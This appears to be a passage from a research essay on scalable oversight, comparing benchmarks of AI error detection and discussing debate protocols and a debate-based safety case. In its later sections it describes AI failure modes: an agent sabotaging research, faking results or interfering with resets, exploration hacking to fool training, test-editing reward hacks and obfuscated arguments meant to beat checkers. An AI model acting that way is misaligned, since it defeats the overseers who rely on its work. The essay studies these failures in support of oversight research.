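Tyen and colleagues also checked whether a model's report of a mistake predicted a wrong final answer. Many of the models scored below 78 on their measure, the score for predicting "wrong" every time. This tests the answer rather than the reasoning. When the researchers told a model where the first mistake was, its results improved on all five tasks, which suggests that finding the mistake was the main obstacle at the time.

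*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems, from school exercises to Olympiad questions. Twelve open models wrote the solutions, and experts with doctoral-level training marked the earliest error. Steps after the first error are often hard to classify. If one step gives x = 2 when x is really 3, the next may be correct algebra applied to the wrong number.

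In the hardest of the four problem sets, 52% of the solutions with a correct final answer contained a wrong step, compared with 3.5% in the easiest. A test that checks only answers would therefore have passed many flawed arguments. Zheng and colleagues kept a solution only if three experts, out of at most five, agreed on its label, and discarded about 30%, so their test leaves out errors whose location experts dispute.

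A model can also name the right step for the wrong reason. *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a critic that picked the faulty step in a *ProcessBench* problem about handshakes, then "corrected" the answer to 22. The correct answer was 12. An overseer who can check the step herself may still find the error, but one who relies on the critic's explanation will end up with another wrong answer.

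### Both scores on the same solutions

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for recent competition problems, with errors that occurred naturally. People spent more than 500 hours labelling the 1,860 steps. The models under test labelled every step as right or wrong. If a model labelled any step as wrong, it counted as rejecting the solution, and the first such step counted as its answer for where the error was.

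Because the verdict and the location come from the same labels, a model's accuracy on sound solutions is the same for both. The averages that Pandit and colleagues publish are therefore enough to work out how each model did on the flawed solutions alone:

| Model | Sound solutions accepted | Flawed solutions rejected | First wrong step named, out of all flawed solutions | First wrong step named, out of flawed solutions rejected |
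|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86% | 94% | 68% | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81% | 91% | 51% | 57% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 88% | 80% | 51% | 64% |
| o3 | 90% | 76% | 46% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98% | 59% | 24% | 41% |

The solutions have about nine steps on average, so even Claude Sonnet 4 did much better than random guessing. When GPT-5 rejected a flawed solution, it named the right step nearly three times out of four. In about a quarter of all the flawed solutions, GPT-5 recognized that there was an error but named the wrong step.

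Not all of those cases are detection without location. A model may reject a flawed solution because it objects to a harmless step, so its verdict is right only by luck. GPT-5 rejected 14% of the sound solutions, so it probably also rejected some flawed ones by luck. If only one solution in ten were flawed, fewer than half of its rejections would be right. A model may also notice an error only at a later step, where its effects become visible. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) is about this problem and describes finding the earliest error as difficult even for strong checkers.

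Pandit and colleagues also treat 50% as the score for random guessing when a model must locate the error, but this is too high. A guesser who says "no error" half the time and otherwise picks one of nine steps at random would have a balanced accuracy of about 28%. Llama-3.3-70B scored 49% for location, but the harmonic mean of its accuracies on correct and flawed solutions was only 2.5%, because it accepted almost every solution.

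How well models locate errors also depends on the prompt. When asked only for the first wrong step, GPT-5 located errors with a balanced accuracy of 71%. Asking it to label every step raised this to 77%, and the same change raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 52% to 66%. Tyen and colleagues had seen a similar improvement with GPT-4, from 40% to 53%, but checking each step separately also produced more false alarms on reasoning without mistakes.

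Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, found that models often wrote formal logic proofs containing an invalid inference that the same models rejected when shown it on its own. Some errors may therefore be easy to judge but hard to notice in a long argument. In an obfuscated argument, by contrast, the crucial steps are themselves too hard to judge.

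#### Results with models from 2026

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSieve*, tested newer models on 350 competition-style proofs in algebra and number theory and 200 university-level proofs. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, wrote the proofs, and experts marked the first wrong step in each flawed one. The models read each proof and gave either that step or the answer "correct":

| Model | Competition: right verdict | Competition: right verdict and step | University: right verdict | University: right verdict and step |
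|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88.3% | 72.3% | 87.0% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.9% | 70.9% | 77.5% | 70.0% |
| Opus 4.6 | 89.1% | 71.7% | 77.0% | 64.5% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 71.1% | 48.0% | 82.0% | 72.0% |

Accepting a sound proof counts as a success in every column, so the two scores differ only because of flawed proofs that a model rejected while naming the wrong step. GPT-5.4 did this on 56 of the 350 competition proofs and 24 of the 200 university proofs.

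The gap between detecting errors and locating them varies greatly by subject. In abstract algebra, GPT-5.4 gave the right verdict on 37 of 40 proofs and never misidentified the faulty step in a flawed proof it rejected. In convex analysis, it gave the right verdict on 25 of 30 proofs but got both the verdict and the step right on only 15. These groups are small, but an overall average can hide a field in which a model is much worse at locating errors.

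Wang and colleagues also built a system that splits each step into smaller inferences and translates the suspicious ones into the formal language Lean. A translation can change the meaning of a claim, so the system uses Lean's result only if the translation appears faithful. On the competition proofs, this raised GPT-5.4's verdict score to 93.7% and its location score to 81.4%. Without the faithfulness check, the location score was 70.9%, slightly lower than GPT-5.4's score without the system.

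A simpler version that only split up the steps raised the location score from 72.3% to 75.7% but barely changed the verdict score, which went from 88.3% to 88.6%. A method can therefore help an overseer locate errors even if it hardly improves her ability to tell whether there are any.

Newer models also make a different mix of mistakes. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 at a high reasoning setting accepted 112 invalid proofs and rejected 95 valid ones, almost all of them because it was too strict. The smaller Intern-S2-Preview-35B accepted 251 invalid proofs but rejected only 17 valid ones.

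How strict a checker should be depends partly on what counts as an error. The instructions in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) distinguish genuine gaps, which need a substantial new argument, from details that experts would consider obvious and mistakes that are easy to fix. A checker that treats all three as fatal will reject many proofs that mathematicians would accept.

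*Heterogeneous Strategy Learning in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) used GPT-6 Astra to locate errors in solutions already known to be wrong. Another OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, checked 48 of the locations GPT-6 Astra named and confirmed an error in 42 of them, or 87.5%. This figure measures precision, so it doesn't show how many errors GPT-6 Astra missed. The check was also done by a model instead of people, and two models from one company may make the same mistakes. Since every solution was wrong, the study didn't test whether GPT-6 Astra could tell flawed solutions from correct ones.

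### Errors in scientific papers

Research papers are much longer than competition solutions and depend on more background knowledge. SPOT, the benchmark in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025), uses real errors that authors acknowledged or that retraction notices describe. It contains 91 errors in 83 papers, according to *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025). A model succeeds if its report includes the known error, so the score measures how well models locate errors. Every paper in SPOT is flawed, so a model could get every verdict right by rejecting them all.

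Progress on SPOT has been fast. The best original result on errors in equations and proofs in its mathematics and computer science papers was 21.1%. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) estimates that a single call to a language model would now catch more than half. However, a language model also did the grading, and it may accept a report that names the right theorem but raises an irrelevant objection. Extra false alarms would not lower the score either, although they would take up an overseer's time.

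Xi and colleagues inserted errors into machine-learning papers from a 2025 conference. GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro picked one of a paper's main claims and rewrote passages so that they no longer supported that claim. This produced 713 flawed papers. Human reviewers examined 118 of the inserted errors and judged more than 90% genuine.

The models under test could list up to ten suspicious passages, in order of importance:

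| Model | Error among its first three passages | Error among its first ten passages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.2% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 16.3% | 35.2% |
| Grok 4 | 16.3% | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.6% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15.7% | 19.8% |

Even with the best model, an overseer who could check only three passages would have found the error less than one time in five. As with SPOT, every paper contains an error, so a verdict score would not be meaningful. These models are about a year old, and the recent improvement on SPOT suggests that current ones would do better.

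### Right verdicts that don't come from reading the argument

A model can often tell that a solution is wrong by solving the problem itself and comparing answers. Like comparing the totals in the database example, this can detect an error without any understanding of the steps. The shortcut is harder to use on *Hard2Verify*, because 78.5% of its solutions answer open-ended questions, which may have no short answer to compare. When the task is to prove a statement already known to be true, a second proof doesn't show whether the first one works.

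A model could still do well by judging the author instead of the argument. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 72 of the *Hard2Verify* solutions, and only four were entirely correct. A checker that recognised Claude's style and rejected all its solutions would judge 68 of the 72 correctly, or 94%, without checking any steps. Balanced accuracy penalises this strategy when computed on Claude's solutions alone, but the penalty is smaller when the test combines several authors whose solutions differ in quality.

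Knowing the right solution doesn't necessarily help a model find the error, either. *LLMs cannot spot math errors, even when allowed to peek into the solution* (2025) tested whether models could locate the first error in a student's work when given the reference solution. A reference solution makes it easy to see that the student's answer is wrong, but its steps may not match the student's if the student used a different method.

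A high verdict score is therefore weak evidence that a model has checked the argument, and it may not carry over to questions the model can't solve on its own. A high location score is better evidence, because a model can't often identify the right step without some information about the argument.

### Errors that nobody chose to hide

Most of the errors in these tests are ordinary mistakes, so the detection rates don't measure how well a checker would do against a dishonest author who selects errors that it misses. GPT-5 caught about 94% of the flawed solutions in *Hard2Verify* and accepted the other 6%. An author who could try similar flawed solutions on a copy of GPT-5 would need about 16 attempts, on average, to find one that it accepts.

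*FLAWS* includes a mild form of this selection. Xi and colleagues discarded errors that seemed too easy, then asked a new copy of the model that had inserted each remaining error to find it. GPT-5 missed 632 of its 1,358 errors and Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 1,560 of its 2,971, about half in each case. The benchmark uses only missed errors, which partly explains the low scores. The selection is mild because the model searched for each error only once and wasn't trained to choose errors that other models would miss.

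The author of even a well-hidden error of this kind knows where it is, unlike the author of an obfuscated argument. The people who arrived at obfuscated arguments in the 2020 debates were trying to win and revised their arguments in response to their opponents, whereas the models that wrote the solutions in *ProcessBench* and *Hard2Verify* were only solving problems. Good scores on these solutions are evidence about honest mistakes, but they don't establish that an opponent could find the flaw in an argument built to defeat that opponent.

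### What kind of experiment would reveal obfuscation

Irving considers the experiments since 2020 too weak to detect obfuscation and wants better datasets. Barnes wants studies to test judges for very high reliability, and objects that a study designed only to beat a baseline needs many debates, so each debate has to be cheap and shallow.

Rough arithmetic supports her. Suppose debate raises judges' accuracy from 70% to 80%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this improvement at the usual significance level, a study needs about 290 debates and another 290 judgements without debate. By contrast, three wrong verdicts in 20 debates would be strong evidence against a claim that judges are 99% reliable, because judges that reliable would make three or more mistakes in only about 1 in 1,000 such studies. With only 20 debates to run, researchers could make each one long and difficult.

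Under the high standard, showing that a method works takes many more debates than showing that it fails. It takes about 300 debates without a wrong verdict to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. Barnes's approach is therefore best suited to finding failures, which a study of obfuscation has to do first.

Recent experiments with human judges don't necessarily address the problem. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) uses 100 hand-built items on ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, such as mirror life. In each item, one debater gets a correct statement and the other an incorrect one, and the judges start with either a true or a false view of the general topic. This design can test whether debate corrects a judge's false belief, but it doesn't require the incorrect side to have a long argument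 whose flaw neither debater can find.

AISI's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation*, part of its research agenda, asks for a dataset of debate questions on which a dishonest system could successfully use obfuscation. Where obfuscation succeeds, the honest debater would identify the faulty step little more often than chance. The dataset's builders would still need to know where the flaw is, or at least have independent proof that the conclusion is false. They would also need sound arguments of similar length and complexity, because otherwise a judge could do well by rejecting every long argument.

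## Which safety claims can rest on detection alone

Until researchers run such experiments, a developer who wants to use a very capable system has to argue for its safety without knowing whether anyone could locate the flaws in its work. Part of that argument doesn't require locating them, because it depends only on how often the system is wrong.

### A safety case built on debate

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by Buhl, Pfau, Hilton and Irving, outlines one for a hypothetical company that uses a slightly superhuman AI agent for its own AI research. The company worries that the agent will sabotage the work, for example by faking results. The agent runs in an offline datacentre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The company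 then resets the datacentre. A second copy of the system answers researchers' questions but can't run code.

The company trains the agent through debate and keeps training it while it is in use. The safety case makes four claims:

1. Training has brought the agent close to an equilibrium of the debate game, where neither side could gain much by playing differently.
2. At any such equilibrium, the agent is wrong in at most a small fraction of cases.
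3. Continued training keeps the error rate low during use.
4. Errors at that rate can't cause unacceptable harm.

Nobody can test the second claim against an answer key, because the company wants the agent for questions that people can't settle. Buhl and colleagues therefore compare debate with an imaginary process called M, which writes out every possible argument and counterargument and has a simulated human judge rule on every path through the resulting tree. The claim requires that the trained agent give the same answers as a slightly perturbed version of M, and that those answers be true for most questions. The perturbation allows for training that gets close to an equilibrium without reaching it. The claim also depends on stability, meaning that the remaining small errors don't change the answer. The sketch has a placeholder for evidence of stability but doesn't supply any.

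Obfuscated arguments would break the first part, because a debate that follows a single path could reward an answer that M, which visits every step, rejects. The sketch relies on prover-estimator debate to prevent this, and the corrected theorem of July 2026 now proves that it does so for stable arguments.

M could also be wrong if, for example, a debater uses "safe" to mean "passes the tests" in one branch of the tree and "harms nobody" in another. Each claim at the bottom would be true in the sense used in its branch, and a judge who sees one branch at a time wouldn't notice the switch. Cross-examination penalizes this kind of inconsistency, but prover-estimator debate doesn't.

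The fourth claim restricts the safety case to low-stakes settings, where the harm one decision can do, multiplied by the number of decisions before the next round of training, is small compared with everything at stake. The company can't tell which errors the judges miss, so it assumes each missed error does as much damage as possible. It then has to show that sabotage would take more bad actions than the agent is likely to manage in one run. Where a single action can do great harm, the third and fourth claims both fail, because retraining comes too late and one error is enough to cause that harm. Even for low-stakes settings, Buhl and colleagues don't consider the argument strong with current techniques.

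### What each use requires

An overseer does more with a verdict than feed it into a safety case, and some of those uses require much more information than others:

| Use | Weakest guarantee that is enough |
|---|---|
| Setting the reward in training | Non-acceptance |
| Withholding an output | Non-acceptance |
| Judging whether training has worked | A reliable average score, with no verdict on any single argument |
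| Telling others that an output is flawed | Detection |
| Repairing an output | Location |
| Explaining what is wrong with a refused output | Location |
| Clearing a false alarm | Location |
| Checking the overseer's own judgement | Location |

A training reward is a single number, and the training algorithm doesn't use the reason behind it. But the number has to be mostly right. Li and colleagues point out that AI systems in slightly misconfigured programming tasks often learn to edit the tests so that they always pass. Some of those systems then behaved dishonestly in settings unrelated to programming.

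Withholding an output requires no reason either. In the safety case sketch, a version of the model trained as a checker holds several debates about each research paper, and the company uses the paper only if it passes all of them. This rule catches flaws that a single debate would usually miss, but it also blocks some sound papers. If each debate has a 15% chance of catching a particular flaw, 18 independent debates catch it about 95% of the time. If each debate also has a 2% chance of wrongly rejecting a sound paper, the same 18 debates block about 30% of sound papers.

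A company may accept that loss when the alternative is a serious mistake. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers AI agents that do safety research, including assessing whether the next generation of agents is safe. Three of the four people behind the sketch co-wrote the paper. It distinguishes a company that fails to make the next agent safe and knows it from one that fails and believes it has succeeded. Detection is enough to turn the second failure into the first. The company would know not to deploy the new agent, even if it had no idea how to fix it.

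Repairing a refused plan takes more than detection, because knowing that there is an error somewhere doesn't show what to change. Whoever wrote the plan is in the same position as the overseer in the database example before she knew about stage six. Under the October 2026 protocol, one kind of refusal does come with an explanation, because the overseer can point to a split that depends too heavily on one subclaim, even though she hasn't found anything false.

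Knowing where the alleged flaw is also lets the overseer check both the alarm and her own judgment. If a critic objects to step 412 and that step turns out to be correct, she can dismiss the objection, although another step may still be wrong. If the outcome depended on her own verdict on step 412, she can ask people who know more about it to check that step. With only a verdict on the whole argument, she has no specific step to ask them about.

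### Reading success off the score

Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that a developer can tell from the prover's average score whether prover-estimator training has worked. With a stability of 4 and three splits, as before, an honest Alice earns at least about 0.0039 points, and a good enough Bob limits any Alice to that amount times her share of correct answers, plus a small margin. If she averages 0.0038 against such a Bob and the margin is negligible, the developer can conclude that she is right on at least 97% of questions, without having an answer key or finding any flaws.

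The measurement takes many debates because the differences in average score are small. In the earlier example with one false claim among a thousand, Alice usually earned 0.001 points and occasionally lost almost a whole point. If scores vary that much, about 1,000 debates give her average to within 0.002, enough to tell 0.0039 from zero. Telling an Alice who is always right from one who is right 90% of the time takes about 100,000 debates.

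The reading also depends on how well Bob plays. If Alice hides flaws that he can't find, she can earn far more than an honest prover. An average well above 0.0039 is therefore a bad sign, because it proves that a better Bob could have kept her average lower. An average close to 0.0039 is reassuring only if Bob is already playing about as well as he can, because a weak Bob could lose enough on a few questions to offset her wrong answers elsewhere.

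A low average shows that training hasn't achieved its aim but, like a low score in a single debate, not why.

### The argument from incentives

The case for doing without location has three premises:

1. A flawed argument earns less than an honest one.
2. The system is able to make the honest argument.
3. Training finds the behaviour that earns the most.

If all three are true, the trained system has no incentive to make flawed arguments and will rarely do so, even if nobody catches it making a particular error. A developer who adds the third and fourth claims of the safety case, about behaviour during use and tolerance of errors, can conclude that the system is safe to use.

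The reasoning is sound and explains why a protocol can be valuable even if it never locates a flaw. But it supports a claim about how the system usually behaves, which is weaker than a claim about the particular argument the overseer is checking. Each premise also has exceptions.

#### Sound arguments that earn nothing

The second premise fails when the only honest argument is unstable. Prover-estimator debate rewards a sound but unstable argument about as much as a flawed one, so training does not favor the truth on that question.

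Buhl and colleagues reply that this reduces usefulness but not safety, because the protocol returns no answer when an argument is unstable. That would protect an overseer who acts only on accepted answers. However, the published protocol returns a score, and on a single question the scores for a stable and an unstable argument may differ by a few thousandths of a point. The overseer would have to run many debates on that question to turn the score into a refusal, and the theorem guarantees only that the scores are right on average across questions. The October protocol suits this purpose better, since a split that is too sensitive loses at once and anyone can verify the calculation.

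How much the refusals reduce usefulness depends on the work. A company that wants suggestions for experiments can ignore the ones it can't verify, but one that needs to know whether a particular model is safe can't substitute an easier question.

#### Rare errors and high stakes

An average error rate allows occasional errors, and whether they are acceptable depends on how many it takes to do serious harm. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions in each run, and each action independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being bad. If sabotage takes five bad actions, about one run in 270 contains enough of them, but if it takes only one, 63% of runs contain enough.

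But errors may not be independent. An agent could have the same average error rate if it behaved perfectly in 999 runs and took only bad actions in the thousandth. In the sketch, resetting the datacentre is meant to isolate the runs, so that errors from several of them can't add up to sabotage. It doesn't prevent the errors from all falling in one run. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that the agent might interfere with the reset. They add that copies of the agent might coordinate without communicating, because each can predict what the others will do.

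They have some hope of extending the method to higher stakes. The company could let the agent propose many actions and use debate to examine them before the agent carries any out. This would reduce the harm from errors, but they say it wouldn't be enough to support the fourth claim where a single action can be disastrous.

The protocol of Li and colleagues is better suited to a single important decision, because its guarantee holds on every question and the overseer can repeat the debate until the remaining risk is small enough. In the earlier examples, that took 47 human judgements for two levels and 3,067 for five. A company might collect that many judgements to decide whether to deploy a new model, but not to check every action of an agent.

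#### Errors that people share

Both theorems assume the human's answers are correct. Random mistakes tend to cancel out over many rounds of training, but when most people make the same mistake, training rewards it every time.

Experiments suggest that people who check an AI system's answers do share biases. In a preliminary study in *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), 192 people answered difficult two-choice questions after talking to a version of GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time, compared with 69% for people who could talk to it and 73% for those who also read its arguments for both answers. In the main experiment, 106 freelancers checked GPT-4's answers about law, surgery and the invented language Lojban by researching them online. The research made them more confident in the model's answers, even when they were wrong.

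Recchia and colleagues tested only simple methods and say their results reveal little about the promise of scalable oversight in general. But the second result also raises a problem for a location guarantee. If an overseer researches a false step and becomes more convinced that it is true, pointing her to it hasn't helped.

Training can make this worse. Bowkis and colleagues argue that a system trained for human approval will keep the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch. For example, if half of 100 errors are easy to catch and half are hard, reviewers who catch 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones will catch 50. If training removes those 50 errors, then 45 of the 50 left are hard. The work now contains half as many errors, but an equally careful review will catch only nine of them, or 18% instead of 50%.

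*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposes a way to make debate tolerate some human error. It assumes that people answer at most a small fraction of questions wrongly, say 1%, and that nobody knows which. Bob may then overrule the human's answer on up to 1% of questions. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that would survive errors in any 1% of the answers. To stop Bob from overruling whichever answers hurt him, a frozen copy of him decides which questions to overrule, and the judge tests that copy on a random sample to check that it stays within the limit.

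A 1% human error rate depends on which questions are counted. People might be wrong about 1% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters might steer towards strange questions that people nearly always get wrong. The developer can see which questions the debaters ask, but can't assume that people are 99% reliable on them.

In a comment under Irving's post, Wei Dai asked how to measure people's error rate on questions with no known answers. Irving replied that larger teams with more time and expertise can sometimes give more accurate answers for comparison. Otherwise, he would raise the permitted error rate until the method stopped being useful and then lower it slightly. This fallback gives the developer a number, but no evidence that people's actual error rate is below it.

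#### Sound evidence, badly combined

Sometimes there is no false piece of evidence to find. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten research papers that each support the claim that a new agent is not secretly pursuing its own goals. If each paper independently has a 10% chance of being misleading, the chance that all ten mislead is one in ten billion. If all ten rest on the same assumption, and it has a 10% chance of being false, the chance that they all mislead is one in ten.

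An overseer who treats the papers as independent will be far too confident, even though each paper states its own uncertainty correctly. Checking the papers one at a time won't reveal her mistake, which lies in how she combines them. In debate, all parties agree on the combining rule at the start, and the theorems assume it is right. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that existing protocols can't yet handle safety assessments that combine many related pieces of evidence. The corrected definition of stability does cover linked errors, but it only limits the damage they can do under a given rule and doesn't help the overseer choose that rule.

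#### Whether training reaches the equilibrium

The third premise has the least evidence behind it. Guan and Hou found that training barely changed their prover, though their models were small. The safety case sketch supports the premise by citing a result that computers can quickly solve leader-and-follower games small enough to write out as a table. Debate between language models is not such a game, and Buhl and colleagues call this evidence weak.

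They are most concerned about exploration hacking, where a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training never reinforces them. For instance, Bob might never use a type of counterargument he doesn't want people to learn about. Alice could then earn high rewards for flawed arguments, and the scores would look as if training had converged. The safety case therefore needs evidence that neither debater is passing up large rewards, and nobody yet knows how to get it reliably. One proposal is to stop training Alice and train Bob for longer. If her reward hardly falls, she probably wasn't relying on his weaknesses. But if Bob is holding back on purpose, he may continue to do so despite the extra training.

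Li and colleagues avoid much of this problem because their Bob only has to follow a calculation. For simple combining rules, an ordinary program could replace Bob, leaving no second model that could withhold anything. A badly trained Alice could still fail to produce useful answers.

#### An alarm that nobody can check

The argument from incentives doesn't help an overseer who has just received a refusal and has to decide what to do about it. The following numbers are invented. A company's AI system produces 1,000 plans, of which 5% are flawed. The checker refuses 95% of the flawed plans and 30% of the sound ones, the rates that 18 debates gave in the earlier calculation:

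| | Flawed plans | Sound plans | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 48 | 285 | 333 |
| Accepted | 2 | 665 | 667 |

The check works well as a filter, reducing the share of flawed plans from 5% beforehand to 0.3% among the accepted ones. If the company has plenty of other plans, it may not mind losing 285 good ones.

The checker is a poor source of information about any particular plan, because only one refused plan in seven is flawed. An overseer who investigates a few refusals and finds nothing wrong may start to ignore them, and a manager who wants a refused plan to go ahead can fairly say that it is probably sound.

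The overseer could fully review a random sample of refused plans to learn how often the checker is right. If each review takes a week, a sample of 20 would take 20 weeks and turn up about three flawed plans. She still wouldn't know which of the other 313 plans to release, and even a full review may miss well-hidden flaws.

Now suppose the checker also flags a specific step in each plan it refuses, and the overseer can check one step in an hour. She can go through all 333 refusals in about eight working weeks, while full reviews would take more than six years. If the checker always flags a real error when there is one, she confirms 48 flawed plans and releases the 285 sound ones. The company has 952 plans to use, two of which are flawed.

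Real checkers are less reliable than that. On competition mathematics, GPT-5 named the first wrong step in 72% of the flawed solutions it rejected. If this checker names a real error in three-quarters of the flawed plans it refuses, the overseer can confirm the error in 36 of them. She can't tell the other 12 from the 285 sound plans it refused, because the step it named holds up in all of them. Releasing all 297 would raise the number of flawed plans in use from two to 14, or about 1.5% of all plans in use. That may be acceptable for plans that the company can easily reverse. For other plans, she can keep the refusal and ask the system for a new argument, or pay for a full review.
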